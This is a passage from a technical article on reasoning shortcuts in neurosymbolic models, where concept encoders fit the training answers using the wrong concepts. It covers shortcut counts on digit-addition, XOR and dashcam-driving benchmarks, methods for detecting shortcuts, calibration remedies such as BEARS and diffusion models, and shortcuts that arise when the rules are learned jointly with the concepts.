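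Symmetry helps show which rules are at risk. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints that the rules and data impose. In the two-sum task, nothing links the 2 and 3 to the 4 and 5, so the encoder can swap its readings within one pair without affecting the other. Arithmetic with remainders has symmetries even when every digit is linked to every other. If the digits run from 0 to 3 and the answer is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by 4, an encoder can add 2 to every digit, wrapping around after 3, and still get every answer right.

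*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives a cruder example, in which the model only has to predict whether the sum of two digits is even or odd. The encoder can label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The model's answers are then always correct, even though the encoder hasn't learned to distinguish a 3 from a 7.

### Four things that control the count

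Whether a task admits shortcuts, and how many, depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the encoder's architecture. In the condition above, β represents the rules, the range of g represents the data, the objective determines which maps count as fitting, and the architecture determines which maps α the encoder can represent.

A small change to the rules can determine whether shortcuts are possible. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule "answer 2C₁ + C₂" gives each of the four concept vectors a different answer, so it allows no shortcut. The rule "answer C₁ or C₂" gives three of the vectors the same answer, so a model can confuse those three and still be right.

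The number of maps from true bits to learned bits that fit a rule depends on the training data. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) counted these maps, including the intended one, for two rules over three bits. They assumed that each learned bit depends on a single true bit. With all eight combinations in the training data, 6 maps fit the rule "all three bits are 1", one for each ordering of the bits. For the XOR of three bits, 24 maps fit, because an encoder can also flip any two bits. With a single training example, the XOR count rises to 192. The count for the "all three" rule rises to 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative.

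Changing the training objective can rule out concept assignments that the answers alone would allow. If the model also has to reconstruct each image from its concepts, it can't assign two different digits to the same concept. In the two-sum task, this would leave 36 of the 60 assignments.

Architecture was decisive in the XOR example, and it could in principle fix the driving task too. If the "red light" output could depend only on red lights and the "pedestrian" output only on pedestrians, all 26 driving shortcuts would disappear. But this restriction is much easier to impose on digits, which are supplied as separate images, than on a traffic light and a pedestrian in the same dashcam frame.

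### When right answers do guarantee right concepts

Kaifu Wang and colleagues proved a positive result in 2023, which Marconato and colleagues restate for neurosymbolic models. It applies when the same encoder reads each of k inputs separately. The rules are *unambiguous* if filling all k places with one value never gives the same answer as filling them with a different value. Addition of two digits is unambiguous because, for example, 3 + 3 = 6 and no other digit added to itself gives 6. XOR is ambiguous because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0.

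With unambiguous rules, driving the error on answers to zero also drives the error on concepts to zero. The two-sum task shows why, since a pair of 5s was enough to determine what a 5 looks like. But the concept error can shrink more slowly than the answer error. It is at most of the order of the answer error's k-th root, where k is the number of concepts combined in each example. For pairs of digits, a 1% error on the sums is therefore compatible with an error of roughly 10% on the digits, up to a constant factor. With ambiguous rules, an encoder can get every answer right and every concept wrong.

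This explains why the digit reader that Manhaeve and colleagues trained on sums learned the digits. We can infer little from that success about a driving model, which has to find all its concepts in a single image.

A second guarantee, from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, covers any task for which the count of shortcuts is zero. The counts above include only encoders that assign one concept vector to each situation, so the guarantee must also account for encoders that divide their probability among several. If an encoder gives "red light, no pedestrian" and "pedestrian, no red light" a probability of one half each, the probability of "stop" is still 1. When two single-vector encoders fit, so do infinitely many mixtures of them.

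The theorem also rules out the mixtures, provided that mixing two concept vectors with different answers always leaves the model less confident in its answer than the better of the two vectors would alone. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this condition, and Logic Tensor Networks meet it with suitable operators. When it holds, and under the simplifications above, any encoder that fits the answers perfectly has the right concepts.

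Many encoders cannot express the mixtures because they treat the concepts as independent. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with the XOR of two handwritten bits. Given an image of (0, 1), an encoder trained only on answers has no basis for choosing between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it should split its probability between them. But an independent encoder that gives each bit a probability of one half gets the answer right only half the time. Training therefore forces it to become certain of one of the two pairs, and users cannot tell from the concept probabilities that the pair may be wrong.

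### Do trained models take shortcuts?

Counting the possible shortcuts does not measure how often training ends in one. Marconato and colleagues measured this in a 2023 paper, using the XOR of three bits and digit addition, with every combination of concepts in the training data. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks repeatedly until they had 30 models of each kind that fitted the answers almost perfectly. On XOR, all of the models had learned a shortcut. On addition, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the semantic-loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one. When the researchers restricted the encoders so that each concept depended only on its own bit or digit, the share fell to 0% for all three methods on both tasks.

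These results also show that the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to how likely training is to find the intended one. About one in six semantic-loss models found the intended digits, although those are one solution among some 10⁷⁸. Training is clearly more likely to reach some solutions than others. Defenders of the approach can reasonably hope that it will often reach the natural one, but in this experiment it didn't do so often enough to rely on.

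Other experiments use incomplete data or harder images. They withhold the concept labels during training and use them afterwards to score the learned concepts. Two variants of digit addition leave out most pairs. The "even–odd" variant trains on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, in which both digits are even or both are odd. The "half" variant uses certain combinations of the digits 0 to 4. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a tiny version of the even–odd task to show why reading each digit separately isn't enough. If a 0 always comes with a 6 and a 2 always comes with an 8, an encoder can read the 0 and the 6 both as 3, and the 2 and the 8 both as 5, and still get both sums right.

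The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, collects these tasks and adds others known to admit shortcuts. In Kand-Logic, the model predicts whether images of coloured geometric shapes follow the same pattern. SDD-OIA consists of computer-generated traffic scenes. The full BDD-OIA dataset has 16,082 training images from real dashcams, 21 concepts and four actions (go forward, stop, turn left, turn right).

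The scores in the next table are on a scale from 0 to 100. They are accuracy for the "half" variant and F1 for the other tasks. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, even–odd | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | Marconato and colleagues |
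| Addition, half | DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | van Krieken and colleagues |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 | Marconato and colleagues |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | van Krieken and colleagues |

The even–odd result is the clearest example. The encoder scored 0.2 on the concepts, while random guessing among ten digits would score around 10, so its errors are systematic, as would be expected if it had swapped even and odd digits. This training set permits that swap. The "half" model's accuracy on sums fell from 98.2% to 5.8% on combinations of digits outside its training data.

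On real driving images, the model's answer score of 71 is far from perfect, so it doesn't strictly meet the definition of a shortcut, and some of its concept errors will be ordinary ones. The images are also hard and the annotations imperfect. Even an encoder that Marconato and colleagues trained directly on the concept labels scored only about 60 on the concepts, so the model's concept score of 39 should be compared with 60 rather than 100.

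The pattern of the errors is better evidence than the scores. For some actions, the model trained on answers produced the same concept vector for every situation that called for the action, much as the unrestricted encoders did on XOR. Andolfi and Giunchiglia found something similar in their own runs on this dataset. DeepProbLog left about 82% of the available concept combinations unused and scored 8 on the concepts. The three teams' concept scores (39, 10 and 8) differ so much that training and scoring details must matter a lot, but none is close to the scores of models trained with concept labels.

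Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. The benchmark tasks admit shortcuts by design, and very few real applications have the concept labels that would reveal them.

### Does it matter while the answers are right?

One could argue that a car that stops whenever it should is a good car, whatever its variables are called. Marconato and colleagues agree with much of this, writing that shortcuts are not an issue if users want only accurate answers that comply with the rules. A model with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without, and it derives its answers from its concepts just as strictly.

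A shortcut lets a model give right answers from wrong concepts, but it defeats most of the purpose of having named concepts. Someone who cares only about answers could use an ordinary network. On SDD-OIA, the ordinary network that Bortolotti and colleagues trained scored 93 on the answers, compared with 80 for DeepProbLog. The two-part design was supposed to add an explanation and a reusable encoder, and a shortcut can damage both without changing any of the training answers.

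A model can make the right decision and still give a false explanation. For example, a driving model might learn to activate "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never activate "pedestrian". When a person steps onto an empty road with no traffic light in sight, the model correctly stops, but its rules give the explanation "red light, therefore stop". Every step of the reasoning is valid, but the explanation is false because the model used the wrong concept for the pedestrian.

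This is dangerous for anyone who relies on the trace to correct the model. If a supervisor sees that there is no red light and sets that concept to "absent", the model is left with "no red light, no pedestrian", and the rule gives "go". Correcting one concept has turned a safe answer into one that could kill the pedestrian, because the wrong concept was the only thing in the model that represented the pedestrian.

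Reusing an encoder with new rules fails in a similar way. The standard example, from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues, is an autonomous ambulance. A developer takes an encoder that has performed very well in ordinary traffic and attaches rules for emergencies. The rules correctly allow the ambulance to cross a red light but require it to stop for pedestrians. When a pedestrian crosses the road during an emergency, the encoder outputs "red light, no pedestrian", so the ambulance doesn't stop.

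If the encoder swaps the pedestrian and red-light concepts instead of merging them, the vehicle drives on when there is only a pedestrian and stops at a red light when the road is empty. The second error defeats the purpose of the exception. Someone who discovered the swap could repair it by exchanging the two names, but that would not help if the concepts were merged.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the ambulance scenario on SDD-OIA by keeping the concepts and changing the rules. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 80 to 62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 82 to 72. The ordinary network fell furthest, from 93 to 47, which could suggest that even flawed concepts transferred better than none. But a model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, fell only from 90 to 81, so explicit rules were evidently not the main factor in coping with the change.

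Later training can also build on a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues describe a developer who adds the concept "stop sign" to the driving model, together with a rule that the car must stop at one. The encoder already has a variable that activates for various reasons to stop, so it may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

Formal verification, which uses automated reasoning to prove that a model has some property, has the same weakness. An engineer might want to prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian. If the specification takes its definition of "pedestrian" from the trained encoder, the proof is about whatever inputs activate that variable. For the encoder that never activates "pedestrian", the property holds trivially, even if the car never stops for anyone.

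## Detecting and preventing wrong concepts

A model that uses a shortcut still gets the training answers right, so a developer can't detect the shortcut from those answers. The easiest check is to examine the task's rules and the concept combinations in the training data, which together determine which wrong interpretations of the concepts would also give the right answers. A developer can do this before training any network.

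### Checking the task before training

Counting the wrong readings by hand works for two digits or two traffic concepts, but the number of candidate maps grows from 256 for two yes-or-no concepts to 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, for five.

The rsbench suite of Bortolotti and colleagues includes a tool, countrss, that counts the maps without going through them one by one. It represents each map as a grid of zeros and ones, where a one marks which learned value stands for which true value. It then builds a logical formula that is true for exactly the grids that give the right answer on every training example. A *model counter*, a program that counts the ways to make a formula true, then computes the number of such grids. For large tasks, an approximate counter gives an estimate that is close to the true number with high probability.

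This works only if the encoder processes separate objects separately. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that the formula assumes this because it would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. For yes-or-no concepts, the assumption means that each learned concept can depend on only one true concept. Only two maps then fit the driving rule, the intended one and the swap, whereas an unrestricted encoder has 27. The count of two leaves out an encoder that activates "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, since its "red light" depends on two things in the scene. A network that looks at a whole dashcam frame can learn that, so a low count doesn't show that it learned the intended concepts. The tool also doesn't support BDD-OIA, the only rsbench task with real driving images.

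Often a developer only needs to know whether any shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* answers this with answer set programming, in which the programmer states what a solution must satisfy and a solver lists the solutions. Here a solution is a mapping from kinds of image to labels that satisfies all the constraints and differs from the intended mapping. If the solver finds none, the task counts as shortcut-free. The problem is coNP-complete, so it can be very hard in the worst case, but the check took about half a second on the largest benchmarks. (The solver stopped after 10,000 alternatives, and the logic and driving tasks were represented by a few synthetic samples.)

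This method assumes that the encoder gives every image of one kind the same label. Its main theory also assumes that the mapping is one-to-one, so a task judged "shortcut-free" can still have shortcuts in which different kinds of image share a label. For example, the "half" variant of digit addition trains on the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If each of the five labels has to be used exactly once, only the intended mapping fits, and the task passes. If labels may repeat, two shortcuts also fit. In one, the encoder labels 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. In the other, it labels 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2, which gives 4 + 1 = 5 and 4 + 2 = 6.

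A network can use the same label for more than one concept. On this same task, the DeepProbLog models in the previous section got 98% of the sums right but only 43% of the digits. The paper reports counts with and without repeated labels, which for the even–odd variant are 35 and 1 respectively. A developer who wants assurance should use the count that allows repeats.

### Measuring a trained model

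If somebody has labelled the concepts in a set of test images, the developer can measure concept accuracy directly. A *confusion matrix* gives more detail, because it tabulates what the encoder outputs for each true situation. For the driving encoder that swaps its two concepts, the matrix is:

| True situation | Output: neither | Output: pedestrian only | Output: red light only | Output: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
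| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swap appears as two ones off the diagonal. Large matrices are hard to read, so rsbench also computes a *collapse score*, 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concept vectors in the matrix and p is the number of columns with at least one non-zero entry. The score is meant to show whether the encoder gives different situations the same concepts. An encoder that outputs "red light only" in all three "stop" situations uses two of the four columns, so its score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The swapping encoder uses all four columns and scores 0, the same as a perfect encoder.

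A high collapse score is therefore a warning, but a score of zero is only weak evidence that the concepts are right. Bortolotti and colleagues trained Logic Tensor Networks on Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes, and got an average collapse of 0.00 but a concept score of only 35 out of 100. The formula also counts a column as used after a single prediction, so a few random errors can lower the collapse score.

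### Comparing several models

Most developers have no concept labels for their test images, but they can train several models on the same task and compare the concepts the models learn. If only one way of assigning concepts to the images fits the answers, all models that fit perfectly must agree on it. If two models that fit perfectly disagree about a concept, at least one of them is wrong.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, because models with the same architecture and training procedure tend to learn the same solutions, including wrong ones. Van Krieken and colleagues trained ten models with the semantic loss on the even–odd variant. On average, the models got 97% of the sums right but only 0.3% of the digits, and the concept scores hardly varied between runs. Any digit that all ten models agreed on was therefore almost certainly wrong.

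### Why independent predictions hide the ambiguity

When nobody can remove an ambiguity, the model could at least give low confidence to the concepts it affects. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as a separate goal and measured it with *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in a group of predictions and 60% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 30 points. On the half variant, DeepProbLog's calibration error was about 2% for the sums and 69% for the digits, so a user who checked its confidence in the sums would have had no warning that the digits were unreliable.

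Part of the cause is that most encoders treat concepts as independent. In the XOR example, an independent encoder cannot split its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0) alone. If it gives each bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1, multiplying the probabilities gives:

| Bits | Probability | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |

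Half of the probability falls on two pairs that give the wrong answer. If a and b are the probabilities that the two bits are 1, the probability of the right answer is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). This equals 1 only when one of a and b is 0 and the other is 1, so training forces the encoder to put all its probability on one pair.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that the usual training objectives push independent encoders towards overconfidence. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) extended the argument to shortcuts and found that the problem arises for most rules. Some doubt can survive. In the driving task, an encoder can be certain of a red light and give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, since the answer is "stop" either way. But if it is unsure which of the two is there,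 and gives each a probability of 0.5, it leaves 0.25 on "neither" and p(stop) falls to 0.75.

Existing systems don't have to assume that concepts are independent. In DeepProbLog, a programmer can add helper variables that link the concepts. But the experiments above didn't do this, and exact computation becomes harder as the programmer adds dependencies.

### BEARS and diffusion models

BEARS replaces the single encoder with an *ensemble*, a group of encoders whose concept probabilities are averaged. It trains the encoders one after another, rewarding each new one for right answers and for predicting concepts that differ from those of earlier encoders. Another term in the training objective discourages overconfidence within each encoder.

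Suppose one encoder labels every pedestrian and every red light "red light", and another labels them all "pedestrian". For a frame with a pedestrian, averaging their predictions gives "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of one half each. Both lead to "stop", so the answer still has a probability of 1, while the concept probabilities reflect the uncertainty about which concept is present. The two concepts are dependent in the averaged distribution, even though each encoder treats them as independent.

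The push towards disagreement is essential. Marconato and colleagues also tried ordinary deep ensembles, whose members are encouraged to differ but without regard to the rules. On the half variant, these reduced concept calibration error only from 69% to 64% for DeepProbLog and from 70% to 69% for Logic Tensor Networks, whereas BEARS reduced it to 37% and 36%. The small reductions from ordinary ensembles are further evidence that separately trained models tend to make the same mistakes with the same confidence. Five to ten encoders were enough for BEARS in the experiments, but training time grows in proportion to their number.

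The neurosymbolic diffusion models of van Krieken and colleagues need only one network. The network starts with every concept masked and fills in the values over several steps, using the values it has already filled in. In the XOR example, it can set the first bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability and then give the second bit the opposite value, so it produces (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often and never an impossible pair. Within each step the model still treats concepts as independent, so it can reuse existing methods for computing with the rules.

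van Krieken and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. The numbers are concept calibration errors in percent, and lower is better.

| Task | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with BEARS | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, half | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| Addition, even–odd | 81.0 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

The diffusion model is far better than BEARS on digits and slightly worse on real driving images. Both digit results come from a version that uses the rules when it encourages varied concepts, which requires a compact circuit for those rules. The driving result comes from a simpler version that doesn't use the rules this way, and that version had an error of 37.9% on the half variant of the digit task, no better than BEARS. The BEARS paper reports much higher errors for BDD-OIA, 84% before applying BEARS and 58% after, but it scores all the concepts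 jointly, so the numbers aren't comparable.

A well-calibrated model can still have poor concepts. On the even–odd variant, the diffusion model read only 20% of the digits correctly, and its confidence was about as low as its accuracy. That low confidence is a useful warning, but it doesn't reveal the correct digits. In a car, the equivalent explanation would be "a red light or a pedestrian, therefore stop". This is less misleading than a confident "red light", and a supervisor would at least know not to overrule the stop based on the concept name.

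### How much each remedy removes

Other methods try to remove the shortcuts themselves. The two-sum task from the previous section (4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5) has only 60 possible assignments of digits to images, so we can compare several of these methods by hand.

| Added to the two sums | Assignments that still fit |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 |
| Reconstructing each image from its concept | 36 |
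| Predicting whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Predicting the product | 4 |
| Predicting the product and which digit is larger | 1 |
| A concept label for the 4 | 6 |
| Concept labels for the 4 and the 3 | 1 |

The row for products contradicts the overview by Marconato and colleagues, which lists this case as one where only the intended digits remain. Two numbers with the sum 9 and the product 20 must be 4 and 5, but neither operation depends on their order, so the encoder can read the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4. It can also swap the 2 and the 3 independently, which leaves three shortcuts. Predicting which digit is larger removes them, because that answer changes when the digits are swapped.

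The slip shows that even researchers who study shortcuts can easily choose a plausible extra task that leaves a symmetry in place. It doesn't undermine the general point that extra tasks help, and the overview lists this remedy as successful on variants of digit addition. But extra tasks need their own answer labels, and the overview lists no tests of this remedy on its logic or driving benchmarks.

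Reconstruction rules out only encoders that give two different digits the same label. It doesn't rule out an encoder that consistently swaps two labels, and adding it to the product task would still leave all four assignments. The overview reports that it works on digit addition, where each concept corresponds to a distinct shape. A dashcam frame is much harder to redraw from "pedestrian" and "red light", because most of the frame is background. In practice, the developer would need to mark where each object is.

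Processing objects separately was the remedy that reduced the share of shortcuts to zero in the experiments on complete XOR and addition data. It isn't always enough, since the two-sum task has 60 assignments even with separate processing. The overview also says it fails on the coloured-shape task. Colour and shape belong to the same object there, so separating the objects doesn't stop an encoder from confusing the two. For street scenes, the method needs bounding boxes or an object detector, and a detector makes errors of its own.

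A developer can also add rules. The overview suggests a rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. An encoder breaks this rule if it reports a pedestrian as a red light and also reports a green light in the same frame. The rule helps only if the training data include frames with both a pedestrian and a green light. Even then, an encoder that sees the whole frame can report the red light and leave out the green one, so the answer is still "stop" and no rule is broken. No rules can be added for digit addition because the rules of arithmetic are already complete. The overview lists no benchmark results for this remedy.

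Smoothing, which penalises very confident concept predictions, rules out encoders that are certain of one wrong concept vector, but not encoders that divide their probability between two vectors with the same answer. It also conflicts with concept labels, which train the encoder to be certain. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encoded rules and constraints in one matrix and found that how a system couples the rules to the network is critical to avoiding shortcuts.

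### What full assurance costs

Concept labels address the problem most directly. Two were enough in the two-sum task, because each label determined one digit and the sum then determined the digit paired with it. *Constraint-Based Analysis* bounds the number of labels needed for one-to-one mappings. If n mappings fit and each label can take r values, a developer needs at least log n / log r labels, rounded up, to find the right mapping. In the worst case, the developer needs a label for every kind of image on which the mappings disagree.

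The driving data look closer to the worst case. The same paper used an automatic procedure to repair a simplified BDD-OIA task by fixing the meaning of one concept at a time, and the procedure had to fix all 21 concepts. Even this count assumes that fixing a concept once fixes its meaning for every image.

A large network that sees the whole frame doesn't satisfy that assumption. It can learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Ruling out every shortcut may then require labelled examples of every combination. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations. The 16,082 training images in BDD-OIA cover less than 1% of these, even if no two images show the same combination. Many combinations can't occur on a real road, but the possible ones are probably still too many to collect.

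Choosing which examples to label can reduce the cost considerably. In the BEARS experiments, Marconato and colleagues started with ten labelled red squares in a coloured-shape task and then requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Choosing at random levelled off at around 75%, and so did choosing by the confidence of an ordinary DeepProbLog model, which was evidently no guide to where the concepts were wrong. (Anchoring each concept to a few labelled prototypes is another way to save labels.)

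According to the overview, concept supervision prevents shortcuts on the digit and shape benchmarks but fails on the real driving images of BDD-OIA, consistent with the concept score of about 60 mentioned earlier. Noisy annotations may explain part of that failure, but they don't explain the result on SDD-OIA, whose computer-generated scenes have exact labels. Bortolotti and colleagues gave a concept bottleneck model about 700 examples with labels for nine safety-relevant concepts, including people and red lights. It scored 61 on the concepts, compared with 49 for DeepProbLog without labels, but its answer score was 60, compared with DeepProbLog's 80.

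That supervision was partial, and more labels might have worked better. But some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary recognition failures. Labels can settle what "pedestrian" means, but the encoder may still miss a pedestrian in a dark or crowded frame. Someone who reads "no pedestrian" in the model's explanation cannot tell whether the encoder has the wrong concept or has missed a person.

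## Rules learned together with unnamed concepts

In the models discussed so far, a person wrote the correct rules before training and named the concepts in them. For many tasks, nobody can write such rules. A concept bottleneck model usually learns the part that maps concepts to answers from data, and developers sometimes train the model without concept labels. Deep Symbolic Learning, a neurosymbolic system, learns an encoder together with a truth table that has one entry for each combination of concept values. When the only labels are answers, training has to determine both the concepts and the rules. The encoder's outputs have no names, so someone has to work out after training what each one stands for.

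### When unnamed concepts count as correct

The swap that caused problems in the driving model is harmless when the concepts have no names, as it was in the knob game. A model may even have a concept that is active when there is *no* red light, as long as its learned rule is "stop if that concept is off or there is a pedestrian".

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* makes this tolerance precise. Let g be the intended concepts, α the map from intended to learned concepts, β the learned rules and β* the correct rules. The model has *intended semantics* if there is a reordering P of the concepts and a reversible relabelling ψ of each concept's values such that

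α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

The first equation requires each learned concept to stand for exactly one intended concept. The second requires the learned rules to undo the relabelling and reordering, then give the same answers as the correct rules. A model that satisfies both gives the right answer for every combination of concepts, including those absent from training. With two yes-or-no concepts, there are two orders and two ways to label each concept, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 encoders qualify, each with its own matching rules.

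A model that fits the training answers perfectly but lacks the intended semantics has a *joint reasoning shortcut*. Its concepts, its rules, or both may be wrong.

### Subtracting instead of adding

In the paper's main example, the task is to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd (answer 1) or even (answer 0). The training pairs include every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by reducing each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtracting the second parity from the first.

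| First digit | Second digit | Learned rule | Correct answer | In training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even | even | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | yes |
| odd | odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | yes |
| odd | even | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | yes |
| even | odd | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 | no |

The model makes no mistakes in training, yet it outputs −1 for a 4 followed by a 7, which isn't a possible answer. The encoder wrongly merges digits, as in the earlier parity example, and the rule subtracts where it should add.

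Readable rules have some value. Anyone who knows that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum would be suspicious of a learned rule that subtracts one from the other. But people mostly let a model learn its rules when they don't know the right ones, so they have less to compare the learned rules with.

### Why joint shortcuts are so numerous

A version with only the digits 0, 1 and 2 is small enough to count by hand. Suppose all nine pairs occur in training, and one encoder reads each image separately and assigns it one of three symbols. The rule table has nine entries, each "odd" or "even".

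The encoder can give the three digits three different symbols in six ways, and the training answers then fix all nine entries of the table. These six models all have intended semantics. But the encoder can also give 0 and 2 the same symbol, since both are even. There are three choices for the shared symbol and two for the symbol of the 1, which gives six more encoders. Each of them uses only two symbols, so the training answers fix only four entries. The other five can each take either value, which gives 2⁵ = 32 tables per encoder and 6 × 32 = 192 joint shortcuts. If the encoder may also exchange the two images, the number doubles to 384.

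That is the figure that *Shortcuts and Identifiability* reports, compared with 11 ordinary shortcuts when the correct rule is fixed. The gap widens quickly with more digits. (The larger counts are estimates from an approximate model counter.)

| Digits | Ordinary shortcuts | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
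| 0 to 7 | 262,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

The counts in the third column are large mostly because they include tables that differ only in entries the model never uses. The last column counts such tables as one. By that count, learning the rules multiplies the number of shortcuts for eight digits by about 16, which seems a fairer measure of the added difficulty. The unused entries can still cause some problems. They appear in the rules a user reads, and a user who corrects a concept by hand may set it to a value the encoder never outputs, so that the answer comes from an entry that training never affected.

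The count doesn't determine which solution training will find, but there is reason to expect one of the simpler ones, because networks tend to settle on the simplest function that fits (*simplicity bias*). For ten digits, the intended solution needs ten symbols and a table with 100 entries, while the parity solution needs two symbols and four entries.

### What trained models learned

The researchers trained several kinds of model on four tasks: digit addition, the parity of a digit sum (with all pairs in the training data), Clevr and the BDD-OIA driving images. In this version of Clevr, each computer-generated scene contains two to four simple objects that vary in shape, colour, material and size, and a logical rule assigns the scene to one of three classes. DeepProbLog received the correct rules, while the other models had to learn theirs. No model had concept labels.

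Since the learned concepts had no names, the researchers first matched them to the annotations as well as they could. To score the rules, they translated the annotated concept values into the model's own symbols, fed these directly to the learned rules and checked the answers. The scores are F1 values from 0 to 100, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
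| Digit addition | Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Digit addition | Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Parity of the sum | DeepProbLog | 99 | 43 | given |
| Parity of the sum | Concept bottleneck | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Parity of the sum | Deep Symbolic Learning | 94 | 7 | 52 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 99 | 25 | given |
| Clevr | Concept bottleneck | 99 | 19 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 69 | 44 | given |
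| BDD-OIA | Concept bottleneck | 62 | 43 | 42 |

Both models in the table successfully learned to recognise digits and add them without being given digit labels or the rule for addition. Digit addition has no joint shortcuts when the encoder reads each digit separately, because two different digits can't share a symbol when sums such as 3 + 3 and 7 + 7 differ.

This result depended partly on training the concept bottleneck model with a small entropy term, which encourages the encoder to use all its symbols. Without that term, the answer score stayed at 98, but the concept score fell to 74 and the rule score to 37. The earlier guarantee for tasks without shortcuts doesn't cover learned layers of weights in general, which may explain the drop.

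On the parity task, the models merged digits much as simplicity bias would predict. Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse score of 0.80, which is what an encoder gets if it uses two of its ten symbols. Its rule score of 52 is about what guessing would achieve. This score measures how well the rules would work with a correct encoder, which would use all 100 table entries, and training with only two symbols leaves 96 of them untrained. The rules may still work with the model's own encoder.

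The bottleneck model on driving images is an exception. It hardly merged any concepts (a collapse score of 0.06), but its concepts were still poor. The researchers suspect it didn't merge them because it was so far from a perfect fit.

### Remedies

Several remedies for ordinary shortcuts did little here. The researchers tested them on the bottleneck model, mainly with the parity task:

- an entropy term that spreads predictions over all concept values;
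- reconstruction of the image from its concepts;
- *contrastive learning*, which trains the encoder to give altered copies of one image the same concepts and different images different concepts;
- all three together;
- training the rule part directly on true concept values paired with the right answers.

None of them improved the concept or rule scores. Contrastive learning reduced merging, so the encoder used more of its symbols, but the symbols still didn't correspond to digits. Training the rules directly didn't help because correct rules aren't enough for this task. DeepProbLog had the correct rules from the start and scored only 43 on the concepts.

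The failure of reconstruction is more surprising, because a model that merges digits shouldn't be able to redraw them, and an encoder that gives every digit its own symbol has the intended semantics on this task. But the image decoder also receives extra variables for handwriting style. The theoretical guarantee assumes that these variables carry no information about which digit is shown, and a network could break that assumption. The experiment also gave the reconstruction term a weight of only 0.01, so it isn't a strong test of reconstruction.

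According to the final version of the paper, concurrent work by Navita Goyal and colleagues proves that a variant of the concept bottleneck model can, with a sparsity penalty, recover the intended concepts from answers alone. It is unclear how far this result extends to realistic tasks. The researchers who ran the driving experiment expect that a sparsity penalty on the linear layer of their bottleneck model would make the model merge concepts more, though they didn't try it.

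Concept labels were the one remedy that improved every score. But they act on the encoder, and the rules can still go wrong.

### Right concepts with the wrong rules

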